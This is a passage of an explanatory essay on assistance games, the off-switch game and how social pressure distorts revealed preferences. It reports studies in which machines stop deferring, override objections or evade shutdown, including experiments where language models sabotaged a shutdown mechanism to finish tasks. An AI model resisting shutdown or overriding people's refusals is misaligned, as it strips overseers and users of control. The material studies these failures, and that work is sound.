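While she sleeps, the assistant can do things she would want in either case, such as checking whether the shift would break the rules on rest. It can also leave some questions until later. Her preference between the surgical ward and the children's ward matters only if she wants to work, so the assistant should ask about the evening first and may never need to ask about the ward. A system that tried to learn her whole reward function in advance would have asked about both.

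*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) extends this to people's biases. Its assistant infers both the biases and the reward function during the task, focusing on the uncertainty that affects its next decisions. The assistant gives advice and leaves the decisions to the person.

### AssistanceZero

Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation, and for years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger world, based on the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block scores +1 if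 it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away. Houses have a lot in common, so the assistant can learn something about the roof from the walls. It can also help with some jobs, such as digging out the foundations, when it knows very little about the rest of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular trial-and-error method, training the assistant alongside a program that imitated human builders. They tested each assistant on houses not used in its training.

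| Builder's partner | House completed | Builder's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from a single noisy score. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version was rewarded only for its own blocks, with an extra training signal for placing correct ones. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that rewarding it this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

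Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules for winning and the effect of each move, but an assistant isn't told the person's goal or her next action. AssistanceZero's network therefore uses the history of play to estimate which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs in each cell of the finished house, and what the person will do next. The search simulates sequences of actions, drawing the person's responses from the network's predictions and averaging each reward over the houses she might be building. The predictions about the house serve the same purpose as the probabilities for θ in the formal game. After training, the assistant performed just as well with the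 search switched off, so its advantage over PPO didn't depend on extra computation at the time of use.

The algorithm still needed a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two of these models maximised reward, one of them roughly as the noisy choice model describes. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with search and finished 44 per cent in five minutes. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the other simulated people. The imitation data came from only five people and 18 building sessions.

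Laidlaw and colleagues then used the compromise model as the builder and compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted what the builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to copy an expert human helper, which corresponds to the first stage of RLHF. Each built about 3 per cent of the house or less and saved the builder four or five actions out of 245. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and saved about 65 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test full RLHF because it is hard to judge which of two single actions is better, such as a step to the left or a step up.

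Sixteen people then built houses themselves. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They did not know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

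This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a few actions and be useful while it does so. But Laidlaw and colleagues solved only the machine's half of the original game. They fixed a model of the person and found the machine's best response to it, so the simulated person never changed their behaviour to teach this particular assistant.

### Learning a shared code

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also study two players who have no agreed plan, but their game repeats. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They have to develop a code in which a particular action by Nadia comes to mean a particular request,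 even though her actions also have effects of their own.

The number of possible codes grows very fast. With five preferences, four actions for Nadia and six responses for the assistant, there are 4⁵ × 6⁴, or about 1.3 million, pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made the problem tractable by treating the assistant's strategy as a set of conventions, such as "if she leaves the offer unopened, decline it". A new convention helps only with preferences that the existing ones serve badly, so it tends to help less as the set grows. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient approximate methods exist for problems that have it.

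They measure success by regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

Their algorithms make the regret per round shrink towards zero when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. So in the long run the players earn, on average, at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed code would have earned. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and the players may do much better in an ordinary game.

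The person's algorithm rarely changes the code, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the code changes. Over T rounds, total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the regret per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant share a codebook from the start, the person can communicate each new code through a series of actions. Total regret then grows roughly as T^(1/2), and the same reduction in regret per round takes about 100 times as many rounds.

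The assumptions are strong. Nadia, like the assistant, has to follow an algorithm, and the assistant has to see the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant would see only her ratings or reactions. Her preferences can vary, but not in response to anything that happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that there are fundamental limits on learning when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

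### Getting the message in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single action can reveal a person's goal. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

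If the robot starts with a 20 per cent probability for A, the person may want A and place a block at the side to show it. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone expects her to do this every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. The probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot finishes B. If she places the block on top instead, she has started B herself. Nothing she can do will get her shape A, and the same is true whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below one third. Having the robot assume she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

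Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling and remove it with a short chain of reasoning. Someone who wanted B and knew how the robot draws conclusions would put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt. So if she puts it at the side, she wants A. The robot needs to reason this way only once. They prove that the result is an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game, for a class of games in which each goal ends up with its own distinctive action. Their method needs a list of candidate goals and a prior that both players know.

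Other researchers have worried that a robot that treats actions as messages will do badly if the person isn't sending any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even when its model of the person is wrong. But the example shows that it can also make more mistakes. If people act as though alone, those who want B will put the block at the side half the time, and a robot that always treats this as a request for A will build the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of cases. The literal robot builds B every time and is wrong in only 20 per cent. If everyone follows the convention, the robot that treats actions as messages is never wrong. It makes fewer mistakes than the literal robot only if more than three quarters of the people who want B put the block on top.

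### Are the games still too small, and the human models too good?

Assistance games worked only in toy worlds until 2025, when AssistanceZero partly overcame that limit. It handles an enormous number of possible goals, but each goal is a fixed blueprint that the person can see, with every block either right or wrong, and Nadia has no such blueprint. The 2026 guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because its algorithms' running time can grow with the number of possible preferences, and no computer could work through 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method is fast, but only for games that a single round of signalling can settle.

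The more serious problem is that the assistant depends on its model of the human. AssistanceZero helped 16 new people after training with a model based on five others, so the model does not have to be exact, at least for building houses. But in simulations of people who were still finding out what they liked, Chan and colleagues found that a robot that did not account for this could leave them worse off than having no help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead proposes an assistant that aims to increase what people can achieve, partly because even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do harm.

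It is also unclear how well assistance games fit the way developers build language models. An assistance game describes how a system should behave while working with someone. Training produces a network that scores well on its training tasks, which doesn't guarantee that it keeps track of its uncertainty about the user. Laidlaw and colleagues propose making the game itself the training task. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and a second model that knew the task would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain nothing by fooling the user unless it also fooled the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. But the simulated user would start with a written description of what it wanted, while real users may be unsure what they want or may ask for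 something else to please their colleagues.

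## When does uncertainty about preferences make a machine defer to people?

An assistant can ask Nadia what she wants and still ignore her answer. To defer to her, it must let her approve, correct or stop its actions. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, even if it has no wish to survive, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He and his colleagues argued that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them stop it, and proved this for a simple game.

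### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to an assistance game with at most one move each. The machine wants to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U, the value of a particular action to her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U. Disabling its off switch is one way to do this.
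- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Since that is never less than U and never less than 0, its average is never less than the average of either:

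E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average, weighted by the machine's probabilities. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

After Nadia turned down the private offer, the assistant put the probability of pressure at 60 per cent. Suppose it could ask the ward manager to take her off nights for a month, which would be worth +10 to her if she has been giving in to pressure and −10 if nights suit her. Sending the request at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Showing her the draft and letting her cancel it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

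The benefit of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that its planned action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that may book Alice an expensive hotel. If Rob considers every value between −40 and 60 equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average and deferring is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5.

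The result also depends on the person's decision being linked to U. If lightning had an even chance of cancelling the assistant's request, waiting for it would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the assistant would do better to send the request at once. The machine therefore has to treat a person's decision to stop it as evidence about what she wants.

### How much human error can deference survive?

Suppose Nadia makes the wrong decision at random with probability *e*, whether or not the request is good for her. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. Sending the request at once is still worth 2, so deferring is worse when *e* exceeds 0.4.

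When the possible gain and loss are equal and the assistant thinks an action is probably good, deferring is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should therefore stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the time.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represented this with the noisy choice model and assumed that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is then:

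σ² × s − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and *s* measures how steeply, on average, her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is the machine's gain from her decisions responding to U. The second is its expected loss if she overruled it at random. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions respond very little to the quality of the driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

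A designer might try to keep a machine deferring to people by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

Some apparent errors come from the way developers collect preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers people who have to choose between options they cannot rank. Nadia may be unable to rank more money against more time with her family. If a form makes her pick one, she may answer differently on different days, and her answers will look contradictory to the assistant. It would then have less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake.

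In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and acts on that estimate. They proved that if its model is correct, the second robot never does worse on average than the first, and that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the second robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn from her orders.

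### What if she objects because of pressure?

Random error poorly describes how people respond to social pressure in the staff room. As an invented example, suppose colleagues will find out about the request to take Nadia off nights. If she doesn't want the change, she always cancels the request. If she does want it, she still cancels with probability *p* because of what the others would think. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*), or 6(1 − *p*), which falls below 2 once *p* exceeds two thirds.

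The same threshold applies if the assistant waits for her decision and then considers ignoring it.

| Assumed *p* | Value of deferring | Chance that she wants the change, given that she cancelled | Value of sending the request anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | −10 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 57% | +1.5 |

A machine that explains objections away as pressure therefore gains a reason to override them. Its value for *p* is only an estimate, and Nadia's objections can raise that estimate even if the machine already strongly suspects pressure. She would cancel 94 per cent of the time if *p* were 0.9 but only 40 per cent of the time if it were 0, so an assistant unsure about *p* should treat each cancellation as evidence of pressure.

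It would also be a mistake to ignore the possibility of pressure. But Nadia may really want the change, so the assistant can try to reduce the pressure instead of overruling her. If letting her approve the request without her colleagues learning of it lowered *p* to 0.1, deferring would be worth 5.4 points, compared with 2 for acting without her.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Milli and colleagues assumed a correct model in their proofs, then used simulations to test incorrect ones. Their robot chose among ten actions, and ten features of each action determined its value to the person. When the robot's model left out some of the features, it obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but still did better than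 one that always obeyed.

Nadia's assistant might know about pay and sleep but not that she looks after her father on Tuesdays. Her refusals on Tuesdays would then look like mistakes. An assistant whose model includes many things that might matter to her is more likely to find a preference that explains those refusals.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether, under its model, it would have obeyed each order had that order come first. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and reduced them only slightly when none were.

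The test can miss a fault that lies elsewhere. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one because its programmers gave both the same label. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The person keeps ordering the good action, and the machine predicts the label correctly every time, but when it starts to act for itself it always performs the bad action. If the good action were "shut down", the machine could pass the test and then ignore every instruction to stop.

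Carey's main example is a sign error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which, and she can advise the machine. But one machine in ten has a faulty reward function that counts the −50 as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because both of the values it considers possible are better than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so on average she would be better off without the machine.

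A shutdown instruction doesn't help her if the machine can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates that it will gain by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to that instruction, she can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from the sound machines and 0 from the faulty ones, or 0.9 on average.

But a faulty machine may find a route on which the shutdown instruction can't reach it. Carey considers two ways to remove the incentive to look for such a route. If designers offer a large reward for shutting down, machines that work properly will shut down too and do nothing useful. If designers compensate the machine for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, it will still avoid the button for any slight gain, such as reusing the button's computing resources. Carey recommends a small shutdown module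 that programmers can verify separately. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module, even when the rest of the code contains serious errors. He thinks this design is feasible but doesn't build it.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Even a machine with a good model might stop deferring after it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group.

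An uncertain machine defers because the person's decision gives it information about its goal. But the machine might get the same information by watching her, asking questions or reading. Once it has that information, her objection no longer changes its estimate. Deferring then brings no benefit, and it risks a worse outcome if she can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information, and they note that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

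The machine can reach this point without becoming certain. Suppose the assistant has studied everything Nadia has written and still thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants fewer nights. It also believes that whether she cancels the request now depends only on who is in the room, with an even chance either way. Deferring is then worth 1 and acting 2. The assistant is as uncertain as it was at the start, when deferring was worth 6, but it no longer expects to learn anything from her decision. In the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a participant who uses the idea of utility uncertainty accepts that it matters only while there is information left to gain, but does not find fully updated deference a very compelling objection.

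People want an off switch mainly for cases in which a machine has learned their preferences wrongly. If it has learned them correctly, little is lost when it stops deferring, because it will do what they want. A machine might be unsure of humanity's favourite colour but certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips. It would ask about the colour, learn the answer and make the paperclips. If its prior gives no probability to people not wanting paperclips, no objection could lead it to conclude that they don't.

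Behaviour often fits several sets of preferences equally well, so a machine could also run out of useful evidence while still holding a wrong view. I think the argument shows that we shouldn't rely on uncertainty as a permanent safeguard, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless in the meantime. Nadia's assistant will keep encountering new wards, colleagues and offers, so it may always have more to learn from her. The problem is more serious for a machine that can predict almost everything she would say.

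### Neth's three assumptions

Neth questions the link between deference and the value of information. The off-switch result resembles a theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility. Under some other decision theories, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes, a machine may refuse information because the information might mislead it. Neth points out that designers might want such a machine, since many people are cautious in the same way.

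The theorem also assumes that the machine is certain it will use Bayesian updating, which philosophers call conditionalisation. Exact conditionalisation can take an impractical amount of computation, so real machines would at best approximate it. Neth argues that if a machine gives any probability to updating in some other way, it should refuse free information for some decision.

The off-switch result needs a third assumption, that the person's response reveals her actual preferences. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose Rob's range for the value of the hotel is −10 to 90, and Alice's answer is misleading with probability *ε*. With probability 0.9 she would like the hotel, at an average value of 45, and with probability 0.1 she would dislike it, at an average value of −5. Deferring is worth:

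0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

I think this third objection is the most serious. Neth's first two points show that exceptions must exist, but not how often a real assistant would meet them. Misleading answers are common, and a confident machine stops deferring once it suspects even a few of them.

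The example also shows that listening is different from deferring, because a machine can satisfy Good's theorem by listening to every objection and then ignoring it. If *ε* is 2 per cent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

One reply is that Rob is right to book, given how confident he is. Neth accepts this if the confidence is reasonable, but the same reasoning could justify something terrible if a machine had a strange prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but they now have to specify a good prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes that proofs based on strong assumptions about machines and people give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems,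 while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

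| Her system | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and waits only when it has version 2 code. She still refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant sometimes bypasses her even though she never makes a mistake and they want the same thing.

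The machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a second version of the example, the system can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant should always wait. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, which raises their average payoff from 1 to 1.33 but reduces her control.

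Garber and colleagues also let the assistant and the person exchange messages. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. But if it can report only somewhat more than before, it may defer less. They also consider a person who doesn't take the assistant's behaviour into account when she decides. Giving her more information can then make the result worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

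This gives Nadia's assistant a reason to show her everything relevant before asking for a decision, including how many nurses are available and whether the shift breaks the rules on rest. But the theorem assumes that she can absorb it all without time or effort, which becomes less realistic as the machine gains more information than she has.

### Priors, rules and the right to refuse

Designers can start with a prior that gives every possible preference a probability above zero. Russell acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a basic guarantee for assistance games depends on assumptions about which preferences the prior allows and how biased it is. A broad prior would let the paperclip machine discover its mistake, and it fits Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features rather than too few. Carey objects that no computer could reason over all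 possible worlds and preferences, so designers will have to take shortcuts that may contain errors. The possibility of human error can also keep an assistant with a broad prior from deferring. If the assistant thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that Nadia dislikes a plan, and that she answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, it will go ahead without asking.

Another approach is to make deference a rule, so that it doesn't depend on what the machine expects to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means the machine first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No expected gain can then outweigh obeying. A finite bonus for obeying would not guarantee this, because a machine that earned 20 points for obeying would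 still disobey if it expected to gain 30 by doing so.

Making a real system follow such a rule is harder. The same paper describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and usually takes precedence over the user's instructions. The rule also has to cover attempts to stop people from giving the shutdown instruction, such as when Carey's machine avoided the button.

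A dedicated stop instruction has the advantage that the machine doesn't need to infer what it means. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking example, no move by the person could correct an overconfident robot, but a stop instruction would at least keep it from finishing the wrong shape.

If *p* really is 0.9 in Nadia's case, always letting her cancel the request is worth 0.6, while sending it without asking is worth 2. The case for letting her cancel anyway is partly that the assistant may be wrong about *p*, and partly that Nadia has the right to refuse whatever the assistant infers about her reasons. Russell writes that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. On this view, her refusal is a decision about her own life as well as evidence of what she wants, and it still counts when she makes it under pressure. An assistant could try to represent this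 by adding to its calculation the value she places on having her refusals respected. At *p* = 0.9, a value above 1.5 would stop it from sending a request she had cancelled. But a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any fixed value, so a right that holds whatever the machine infers needs something closer to lexical priority, where respecting the refusal comes before any expected benefit.

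Someone still has to decide who has this right and over what. Milli and colleagues say that a driverless car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Nadia can refuse a request made on her behalf, but the ward manager and her patients also have a stake in the rota.

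## What can be learned from people who say or choose what others expect?

Nadia's colleagues can see her answer to each offer on the staff-room rota, so she may be answering with them in mind. Mistakes from haste or misreading tend to cancel out over many choices, but social pressure pushes every answer the same way, so an assistant that ignores it will grow more confident in the wrong conclusion with more data.

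### Kuran's theory of preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in the 1980s. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his definitions. A person falsifies her preference when the one she conveys to others (her public preference) differs from the one she would express without social pressure (her private preference).

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that people weigh three kinds of utility before taking a public position. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, expressive utility from speaking one's mind, and reputational utility from how other people respond. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who wants the outcome to be 30 gets the most expressive utility from declaring 30. If other people reward those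 who declare 70, she may declare 30, 70 or something in between, depending on how much she cares about expressive and reputational utility. On a large public question, her declaration hardly affects the outcome, so intrinsic utility has little influence on what she says.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of revolution on this trade-off. The government stands for 0, the opposition stands for 1, and a citizen's private preference *x* lies somewhere between them. Siding with either camp brings more reputational utility as the camp grows, and costs more integrity the further the camp is from *x*. Kuran leaves the exact functions open. In the simplest version, where S is the share of people she expects to back the opposition, her choice is between:

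- siding with the government, worth (1 − S) + (1 − x)
- siding with the opposition, worth S + x

A citizen at x switches to the opposition once S, the share of people she expects to back it, exceeds 1 − x. A citizen at 0.8 therefore waits until she expects 20 per cent. If reputation counts for twice as much, she waits for 35 per cent, and even a citizen at 1 waits for 25 per cent. So a whole population could want the government gone and still support it in public.

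Granovetter (1978) had called this kind of switching point a threshold, which he defined as the proportion of a group that a person would have to see join a riot before joining it. Small changes in thresholds can have large effects. Suppose ten nurses all want fewer nights. Two will complain once they have seen one complaint, and the other eight need to see two, three and so on up to nine. Nobody complains, so the ward looks contented. Then one of the first two has a bad week and complains without waiting. The other follows, which makes two complaints, and the rest join one by one until all ten have complained, even though nine of them want exactly what they wanted the week before.

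Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise even people who had good reason to expect them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe, gives the same explanation for the revolutions of 1989.

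These histories fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. Nobody measured private opinion beforehand, and after a revolution even people who had been content have a reason to say they always opposed the old regime. The theory's lesson about how to interpret choices is easier to defend. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that a man who joins a riot reveals that he would rather riot than not. He may have joined because he thought it dangerous to stay out, without wanting a change of government. Nadia's acceptances likewise show only that she would rather accept than refuse in front of her colleagues.

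### Two effects that resemble it

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers they think others will view favourably. Preference falsification also covers actions, such as taking a shift or joining a riot.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one opinion but believe that most of the others hold the opposite one. Nadia could falsify her preference without making this mistake, if her colleagues do resent refusals. But the two effects can reinforce each other, because every nurse who accepts a night shift to please her colleagues gives them another reason to think that nurses like nights. Telling people what others really think will help only if those people are mistaken about it.

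### Saudi husbands and a job-matching service

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured people's private opinions and then observed what they did. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Each session brought together about 30 men from the same area, who on average each knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked the men to guess how many others in the room had agreed, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three quarters guessed too low.

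Half the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. About 32 per cent of the men who had seen the figure chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives worked outside the home, and it lost about a quarter of the men before the follow-up.

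A system learning only from these choices would wrongly conclude that the two groups want different things. Under the noisy choice model with β = 1, it would infer that the uninformed men value the service 1.21 units less than the gift card, and the informed men 0.75 units less. But the men were assigned to the groups at random, and the informed men learned nothing new about the service or the gift card. The information changed how much disapproval they expected. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so the figure may have persuaded a few who had opposed women working, but the effect was just as large among men who already supported it.

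The gap between 87 and 23 per cent can't be treated as the amount of falsification, because a man can think that women should be allowed to work and have a wife who doesn't want to. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers to questions about how women's work affects the family.

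The husbands' choices were also poor evidence of what their wives wanted. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women, all of whom had previously shown interest in working from home, a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20 per cent more. Among women given no further information, 18 per cent chose the mall job. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women whom the company first told that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. An assistant that learned from the uninformed women's choices would have kept offering most of them work from home.

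### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

People can also be worse off following their own sincere choices. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what it was worth to them to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A student's answers determined whether she would accept a payment that the researchers later drew at random, so she had no reason to overstate or understate her price. The averages for active users were:

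| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers have offered other participants at the same university money to quit | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual measure of a product's value compares using it with not using it while everyone else carries on. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) compare using it with a world in which nobody does. For the average TikTok user, being the only person to quit is $55 worse than the present situation, while everyone quitting is $24 better. Some users stay on a platform they would like to see switched off, most commonly for fear of missing out. This was the main motive for 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and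 76 per cent on Instagram.

A system that learned preferences from platform use would conclude that nearly all these students benefit from the platforms, since 92 per cent of TikTok users and 86 per cent of Instagram users wanted money to quit alone. It would be right about what each student would choose if the others stayed, but it would have no evidence about whether students would prefer that everyone left, because no student can choose that alone.

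The size of the effect is uncertain. By the payment measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users would give something up for everyone to leave, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the Instagram users thought the mass deactivation had just a 45 per cent chance of going ahead. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which involve little social interaction, the students wanted to keep them, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the results.

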